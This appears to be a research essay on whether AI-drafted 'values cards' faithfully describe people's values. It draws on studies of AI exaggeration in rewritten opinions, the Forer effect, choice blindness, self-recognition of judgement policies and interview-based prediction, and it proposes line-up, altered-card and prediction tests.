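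About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions made writers seem more confident than their own paragraphs did, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points. The writers also seemed friendlier, more hopeful and better educated. These changes were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

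The AI paragraphs also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' impressions varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged. If this happens with values cards, different people's cards could look more similar than their interviews did. That would be a particular problem for Moral Graph Elicitation, which merges similar cards.

Rewriting removes personal style as well. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), AI rewriting of people's messages made it substantially harder for a computer to identify who had written them. It had much less effect where the computer could use the topic. A card can lose all of Hanna's style and still describe her accurately, but then only its content can distinguish it from other people's cards. Content as general as "a home that restores me" does little to identify her.

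### Why people approve a draft

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how readily people accept a general description of themselves in a classroom demonstration published in 1949. He gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same sketch, which he had put together mostly from an astrology book. It said, for example, that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. Forer told each student that the sketch was based on their own answers, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

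The students were partly right, since most people are outgoing at some times and reserved at others, but they wrongly thought the test had found out something about them in particular. Later researchers generally found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. Values cards are nearly always favourable, because they include only what a person considers part of living well. They would leave out a wish to impress colleagues, for example, even if that was what the person had in mind when choosing a flat.

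One condition in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues resembles Forer's demonstration. The model received only a number from 0 to 100 showing how far the writer agreed with the proposal, so it had to generate all the reasons itself. Even then, fewer than 30% of writers changed anything in the model's text, and more than half preferred it to the paragraph they had written. The number did show which side they were on, and most people on one side of an issue share some reasons, so the writers may well have agreed with reasons that the model can't have learned from them.

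People will also defend a text that someone else has substituted for the one they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness method to a common way of training language models, in which people compare two AI-written answers and pick the better one. Fifty people made such choices online. Four times each, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page and asked why they had chosen it. They caught 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

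Participants were choosing between unfamiliar answers to other people's questions, so they may not have cared much which one they picked. Their choices matched those of earlier raters only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People know much more about themselves, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a study in which they noticed almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct. To find out where values cards fall between these two cases, a researcher could change one policy on a card after its owner has approved it, then show them the card again. People might miss the change more often if the new policy sounded admirable, and that difference would help separate the effect of flattery from simple inattention.

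### Whether people correct what is wrong

There is a good case for letting a model write the draft. People can often recognise a word they couldn't have come up with, and the same may be true of a description of what they care about. The experienced nurse who can't explain how she knows when to begin speaking might read a draft and say, "Yes, I wait until they stop looking at the door." If the draft is wrong, she can change it.

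Röttger and colleagues provide some support for this. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, even though they had already written their own. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better. They could be right, since a hurried paragraph may express an opinion badly.

But people edited only 23% of the drafts, and the typical edited draft stayed about 96% the same. Bhat and colleagues found that people who edited often swapped a word or shortened a sentence while keeping the model's main idea. The low rate of editing does not necessarily mean that the drafts were good. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues said they would not want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, but then approved drafts that did. Warning another 669 writers about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which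 version they preferred.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to make the drafts more faithful. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work. They also had the model write several drafts and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that would come across most like the writer's own paragraph. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The more faithful drafts also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable, all of which they like to seem.

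The more faithful drafts were not more popular, which suggests that people didn't approve drafts mainly for their accuracy. Values cards could have the same problem. A designer who kept changing the interview to raise the share of people who feel well represented might end up with cards that are more appealing but less accurate.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the idea was his. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues also wrote their thoughts down first and still accepted the exaggerations. Writing first may not make people better editors, then, but it leaves a record that someone else can compare with the draft. Hanna could write a few lines about how she chose her flat before the chatbot asks its first question. If "restores me" then appeared on her card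 but nothing like it was in her notes, the interviewer would know to ask where it came from.

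## Testing a value statement against later choices and self-recognition

Suppose Hanna tells the interviewer that "restores me" was the chatbot's phrase, but that she likes it and means to choose her homes that way from now on. Her card is then wrong about the flat she has, but it may be right about the next one. A statement of someone's values can meet any of three standards:

- It is a true report of past choices if the person really attended to what it lists. On a stricter reading, what they attended to must also have changed what they chose.
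- It is a good prediction if it helps an outsider foresee choices the person has not yet made.
- It is a commitment if the person, by endorsing it, undertakes to choose that way.

A father who has worked nearly every weekend for ten years may say that his children come first. This is false as a report of his past choices and doubtful as a prediction of later ones, but he may mean it as a promise. Another man may correctly predict that he will lose his temper at Christmas without endorsing that behavior.

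The high endorsement figures from the values-card trial don't settle whether the cards met any of these standards.

### Avowals as commitments

Some philosophers think psychologists apply the wrong standard when they treat every statement about oneself as a report. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book, Moran (2004) distinguishes theoretical from deliberative questions about one's mind. "What is it that I feel about him?" is theoretical, because the person must discover a feeling that is already there. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, because the person answers it by deciding.

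Moran argues that people can often answer questions about their own beliefs by thinking about what the belief is about. Someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about themselves. He calls an answer reached this way an avowal. People can speak with authority about such a belief because it is up to them to make up their minds.

If values work similarly, Hanna can answer "do you value quiet?" by considering what is good about quiet. Nisbett and Wilson would suspect her of consulting common beliefs, but on Moran's view she may be making up her mind, which is a legitimate way to answer. This defence doesn't cover the question of what changed her choice last spring, which is theoretical, so no decision she makes now can settle it.

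The philosopher Victoria McGeer shares much of this view but thinks that making up one's mind is often only the start. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, she argues that people rely on one another's self-descriptions and therefore hold one another to them. Saying "I believe this" or "I want this" is partly a commitment to speak and act accordingly.

McGeer and Moran disagree about how people may keep such a commitment. Moran holds that someone who has to produce a desire in themselves by training or with the help of friends remains passive towards it. McGeer replies that beliefs and desires are lasting dispositions, so someone who decides to have one may still have work to do. A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments but, under stress, feel a strong pull to trust her sense of balance, so she does well to have a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot.

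McGeer's other example is Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He has promised to help his young friend Fred marry the woman they both love. When Farebrother is tempted to let Fred ruin his chances by gambling, he tells Fred about the temptation, because this will make it harder to give in. Moran's ideal agent would not need this tactic, but most people who have tried to keep a resolution will recognise it.

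### What a made-up reason can be good for

A confabulated explanation can also become a commitment. Bortolotti accepts that such explanations are ill-grounded and often lead to further false beliefs. In one of her examples, a company director rejects a candidate, Arya, because of a prejudice the director doesn't know she has. The director says she hired a man instead because he was more confident, and so comes to believe something false about Arya as well as about her own decision.

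Bortolotti argues that these explanations have benefits too. They help people see themselves as competent agents who choose for reasons, and people who see themselves this way tend to persist longer with their goals. An explanation also gives others something to question, whereas "I chose at random" may end the conversation.

In a study she cites of graduates looking for jobs, those who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more successful at getting desirable offers. The graduates with the best prospects may have had less reason to notice the changes, so the study is weak evidence that playing them down helped.

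In *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, Jefferson (2018) argues that such explanations can be beneficial because people who have given a reason tend to act consistently with it later. The director might hire the next confident candidate, man or woman. But she might also go on seeing confidence only in men, and her stated reason would then help the prejudice persist. The explanation does good only if she starts to act on it.

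Bortolotti thinks that expecting every self-description to predict behaviour is too demanding. A shopper who says she chose stockings for their softness may not choose the softest pair next time, perhaps because she has no settled criteria for stockings. This is a fair defence of a remark about stockings but a poor one of a values card, because the Meaning Alignment Institute defines a value as something a person *often* attends to.

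A commitment must also show in what a person does, though not in every choice. McGeer accepts that people fall short of what they say about themselves, and says they can put this right by retracting the statement, apologising, explaining themselves or changing how they behave. If Hanna says she values quiet and then rents a flat above a bar because it is all she can afford, she can explain herself. If she does this three times when quieter flats are available, and sees nothing to explain, she liked the statement but never committed to it.

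The setting in which people endorse a card also matters. Farebrother's confession works because Fred will remember it, but nobody is likely to remind Hanna of a card she approved once, at the end of a 15-minute chatbot session.

### Picking one's own policy from a line-up

People who can't state how they choose may still be able to recognise a description of it. In judgement research, a person's policy is the set of attribute weights that best fits their judgements. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested whether people could recognise their own policies, first in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). Participants judged job offers or possible room-mates described by a list of attributes. The researchers then calculated each person's policy and asked participants to find their own among those of other participants.

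In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis on family doctors, Harries (1995) found that people picked out their own policies much more often than they would have by chance. The chance rate depends on how many policies people choose from. With ten, for example, a random guess would be right one time in ten.

Asking people to recognize their own profile avoids several obstacles to free report. Harries mentions that people may withhold knowledge they feel unsure of, or may not know what to ask themselves to retrieve it. They also tend to spread their ratings too evenly when stating weights as numbers. In a 1970 study, 98% of participants said they had used all four attributes, but only 26% had. People who can't give accurate numbers may still recognize a profile that looks like theirs.

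Recognition can also succeed with very little knowledge. Suppose Hanna knows only that her policy ignores kitchens. If no other policy in the line-up ignores them, she will find hers, even if she has no idea how she trades rent against light. If every policy in the line-up ignores kitchens, she may fail, even if she could have described her weights well.

The 1992 results show that people recognise their own policy more easily when other people's policies differ from it. The room-mates or jobs had twelve attributes, which varied independently in one condition and were correlated in another. People's stated weights agreed better with their fitted weights in the correlated condition, yet recognition was best in the independent one. Harries points out that participants' judgements also resembled one another less in the independent condition, where the mean correlation between pairs of people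 was 0.41, compared with 0.58 in the correlated condition.

People recognised the weights they had stated more often than the weights calculated from their judgements in every condition except the one with twelve independent attributes. They may have remembered some of the numbers they had given. Or they may have believed that the stated weights were the ones they used, in which case they were recognising their description of themselves rather than their behaviour.

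### What the doctors knew

Harries ran similar tests with British family doctors, who judged how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. The doctors saw 12 or 13 pieces of information about each patient, of which about four influenced the average doctor. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), by Harries and colleagues, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than those calculated from their decisions.

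In a second study, 30 doctors saw only the information they chose to uncover for each patient. The weights they had stated resembled how often they uncovered each item, but not how much the item influenced their decisions. Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors may know how much they attend to information but not how much they use it.

This fits Nisbett and Wilson's concession that people know what they attend to. Deciding to uncover a patient's cholesterol level is far more deliberate than a glance, which may explain why this result differs from the finding that people are poor at reporting their own gaze.

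However, the doctors had stated their weights after an earlier task, so they can't have been remembering what they uncovered in this one. Harries considers another explanation, that doctors have an ideal of what ought to count and follow it both when they look things up and when they describe themselves. Either way, a list of what someone attends to, such as a values card, could be accurate and still mislead anyone who used it to predict their decisions.

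### How well an interview predicts answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive test of prediction from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and views. The participants then completed surveys, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A language model read each person's transcript and predicted their answers to the same questions.

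People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants repeated the surveys two weeks later. The researchers used the second set of answers to correct the model's score:

ratio = share of answers the model matched ÷ share the person repeated

Suppose a model uses Hanna's interview to predict her answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 66% right. Two weeks later, Hanna gives the same answer to 80% of the questions. Dividing the model's accuracy by her consistency gives 66 ÷ 80 = 0.825. This correction is reasonable because a fifth of Hanna's own answers changed, which doesn't reflect a flaw in the interview.

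A ratio of 0.825 is less impressive than it seems, because flipping a coin would match half of Hanna's yes-or-no answers and score 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625. The ratio can also exceed 1. If Hanna gives her usual answer to each question 89% of the time, with random lapses, she will repeat about 80% of her answers. A model that always gave her usual answer would match 89% of them and score about 1.1.

In 2024 the average ratio was 0.85, with 69% of answers matched and 81% repeated. Random guessing would have matched 27%. Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the new results, with ratios calculated from the averages.

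| What the model had to go on | Answers matched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts, such as age and political ideology | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers on another occasion | 79.5% | 1 |

Demographic facts alone accounted for most of the model's accuracy. Two hours of interview added nine percentage points, a little under half the gap between the demographic prediction and the person's own consistency. Much of that gain remained when the model received less of the interview. It still matched 67.1% of the answers with a random 80% of each transcript removed, and 68.7% with a bullet-point summary.

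These summaries suggest that a short document can keep most of what an interview reveals, which is encouraging for values cards. But in the 2024 version, a brief paragraph that participants wrote about themselves predicted their survey answers no better than demographics did, though it helped more with personality traits. A card with a title and a few attentional policies is closer in length to that paragraph than to a summary of a two-hour interview.

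The interviews didn't improve the model's predictions of behaviour in five economic games, in which participants divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also have given an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

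Part of the failure may lie with the model, which predicted that people would maximise their earnings more than they did. Still, survey answers are themselves introspective reports, and people gave them soon after being interviewed. The interviews predicted these answers much better than they predicted what people would do.

A chatbot can also choose its questions to improve its predictions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues note that users lack perfect introspection. They had a language model ask people about their preferences in recommending content, checking email addresses and making moral judgements, then use the answers to predict their decisions in particular cases. The conversations were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. People also said that the questions raised considerations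 they had not anticipated. This helps someone who wants good recommendations, but it makes the interview a less reliable record of what the person already attended to.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) makes a similar comparison for attitudes towards retirement. It compares real participants' answers, including those to questions unrelated to retirement, with the answers of simulated people, some based on demographics alone and others on survey answers. A values card would need to pass that kind of test, since a card written from a conversation about a flat is supposed to describe something that also matters in other choices.

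### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

Correcting for self-consistency is especially important for moral choices, which people may find hard to make. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Some pairs came up again in later sessions, with the same features but in a different order. Participants changed their answers to the controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time on average, and did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

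A researcher who asked each question only once would mistake some of these changes for errors in a prediction. But the answers were far from random and differed consistently between people. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also gathered kidney choices over two weeks, found that models fitted to each individual predicted better than models fitted to groups.

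In 2025 Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about how they would allocate kidneys, and the interviews show some of the reasons for the changes. Participants gave the same features different importance and described shortcuts that made the decisions easier. Some changed their opinions, and some were less confident in their decisions because they lacked information they wanted. A card that presented one settled policy for such a person would make their views look more settled than they are. If Hanna hesitates between two considerations every time, an interviewer may describe her views most accurately by recording that hesitation.

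### A line-up of similar cards

Reilly and Doherty's method needs few changes to work with values cards. Hanna would see ten cards and try to find hers. The other nine should come from people who gave a similar first answer to the same question, because otherwise she could recognize hers by its topic or politics. All ten should be the versions from before any merging, similar in length and free of personal details.

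Hanna should also not have seen the card before, or she may recognize only its wording. The researchers could have the model write two cards from her interview. They could then show her one for approval and put the other in the line-up a few weeks later.

If 100 people took this test, about ten would succeed by guessing. Sixteen or more would do so only about once in 25 such experiments. But some cards are attractive to everyone, and people readily accept flattering descriptions that would fit almost anyone. The researchers should therefore compare how often owners pick their own cards with how often other people pick those cards. If 30% of owners and 28% of other people pick them, the owners have shown hardly any self-recognition.

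The wording of the question could matter too. Harries describes an experiment by Hixon and Swann in which people with negative views of themselves judged pairs of personality descriptions. They rated the more favourable description as more accurate when asked to think about *why* they were as they were, however long they had to think. When they were asked to think about *what* they were like, those with more time tended to favour the less flattering description. In the line-up, Hanna should therefore be asked what she attends to and given time to answer.

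If people clearly succeeded in recognising their own cards, that would show that the cards contain something individual and that their owners know it. It wouldn't show that this influenced their choices, since Hanna might recognise her habit of thinking about noise even if noise didn't affect what she chose. If people failed, independent readers could try to match the cards to the interview transcripts, which could help to explain why. If the readers also failed, the cards had probably lost whatever distinguished the interviews. If the readers succeeded, the cards would be faithful to what people had said, and the owners' failure would suggest that they didn't recognise what they had said as distinctively theirs.

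### A secretly altered card

In a line-up, people know most cards are wrong. A choice blindness test would show whether they check a card when they assume it is right. A few days after Hanna approves her card, researchers would replace one policy on it and ask her to correct anything that doesn't fit.

The replacement should vary between participants. Some would see a policy from the card of someone with similar views, some a policy that conflicts with the original, and some a paraphrase of the original. Another group would see their original card unchanged, because some people will correct even a policy they approved earlier. If 50% of people correct a policy taken from a similar person's card and 20% correct their own unaltered one, only the 30-point difference is evidence that people noticed the replacement.

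Researchers would also have to ask participants afterwards whether they had suspected anything without saying so, as the Tübingen team did. They should then promptly explain what was changed, because altering people's answers in earlier studies shifted some participants' political views for at least a week.

If most people missed even conflicting policies, their approval of the original card would be very weak evidence that it was accurate. If they caught the conflicting policies but missed those from similar people, approval would show only that a card is roughly right. High detection rates would be encouraging, but Hanna could notice a change by remembering the text of her card without knowing whether it was true. Researchers could reduce this problem by altering the card before she first sees it and comparing how often she objects to the altered policy and to the real ones.

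### Unseen choices and a stranger's card

Neither test involves any choices. To find out whether a card predicts choices, researchers could give Hanna's card to a person or a language model that knows nothing else about her, and ask which option she took in 40 new cases. The same predictor would then try again with the card of a stranger who holds similar views, and once more with no card.

Suppose it matches 66% of Hanna's choices with her own card, 63% with the stranger's and 61% with none. If she repeats 80% of her choices, her own card has a ratio of 0.825, but the stranger's is nearly as high at 0.79. Only three percentage points, or about one choice in 40, come from anything particular to Hanna. Researchers would therefore need many participants, and they would learn more about the method than about her card.

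The test needs cases where the two cards imply different choices. If both imply that Hanna should take the quieter flat, her choice can't show which card predicts better. Values cards also don't rank a person's values, so a case where two of Hanna's own values conflict would test for a ranking that her card was never designed to provide. It would also be useful to make a prediction from the full transcript. If that prediction is much more accurate than the one from the card, the model left out something important when it wrote the card.

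The timing of the choices can help separate the three standards. Researchers could collect some choices before the interview and others afterwards, and show the finished card to only a random half of the participants.

| Choices the card predicts | What success would support |
|---|---|
| Made before the interview | The card truly describes a pattern in past choices |
| Made later by people who never saw their card | The pattern continues, or the interview created one |
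| Made later by people who saw and approved their card | The pattern continues, or people act on what they approved |

If the card predicted later choices equally well whether or not people had seen it, approving it had probably made no difference. If it predicted better for those who had seen it, they would have begun to live up to it, as people should with a commitment. A card that failed to predict Hanna's earlier choices but predicted her later ones would be a poor record of her and perhaps a good resolution. Researchers should test this over months, with choices that require some sacrifice, because people can easily stay consistent with a card for an afternoon.

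### A second interview by someone else

A different interviewer might have written Hanna a different card. To test this, a second interviewer, either a person or a chatbot built on a different model, would talk to her a few weeks later, without seeing the first transcript, and write a second card. Judges who didn't know whose cards they had would then try to pair each person's two cards.

Some cards would differ because people had changed their minds or talked about another episode, so a comparison group should have the same interviewer twice. Suppose judges correctly pair 70% of the cards when the interviewer stays the same and 40% when the interviewer changes. That difference would be evidence that the interviewer supplies much of what is on a card. If the figures were equally high, the content would more probably come from the person. If both were low, either people's accounts of their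 values are unstable or one interview is too short to capture those values.

Pilot tests by Park and colleagues give some reason to expect that a good chatbot and a good human interviewer would get similar material. Transcripts from the AI interviewer predicted people's answers as well as transcripts from trained human interviewers using the same script. But a values interview leaves much more to the interviewer than a fixed script does, and two transcripts can predict answers equally well while emphasising different things.

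Two cards could also agree for reasons other than accuracy. Hanna may remember what she said the first time and want to be consistent. Two chatbots trained on similar text might both take a remark about open windows to mean that she values a home that restores her. The judges should therefore also see what she said in each interview and check whether the two cards share anything she never mentioned.
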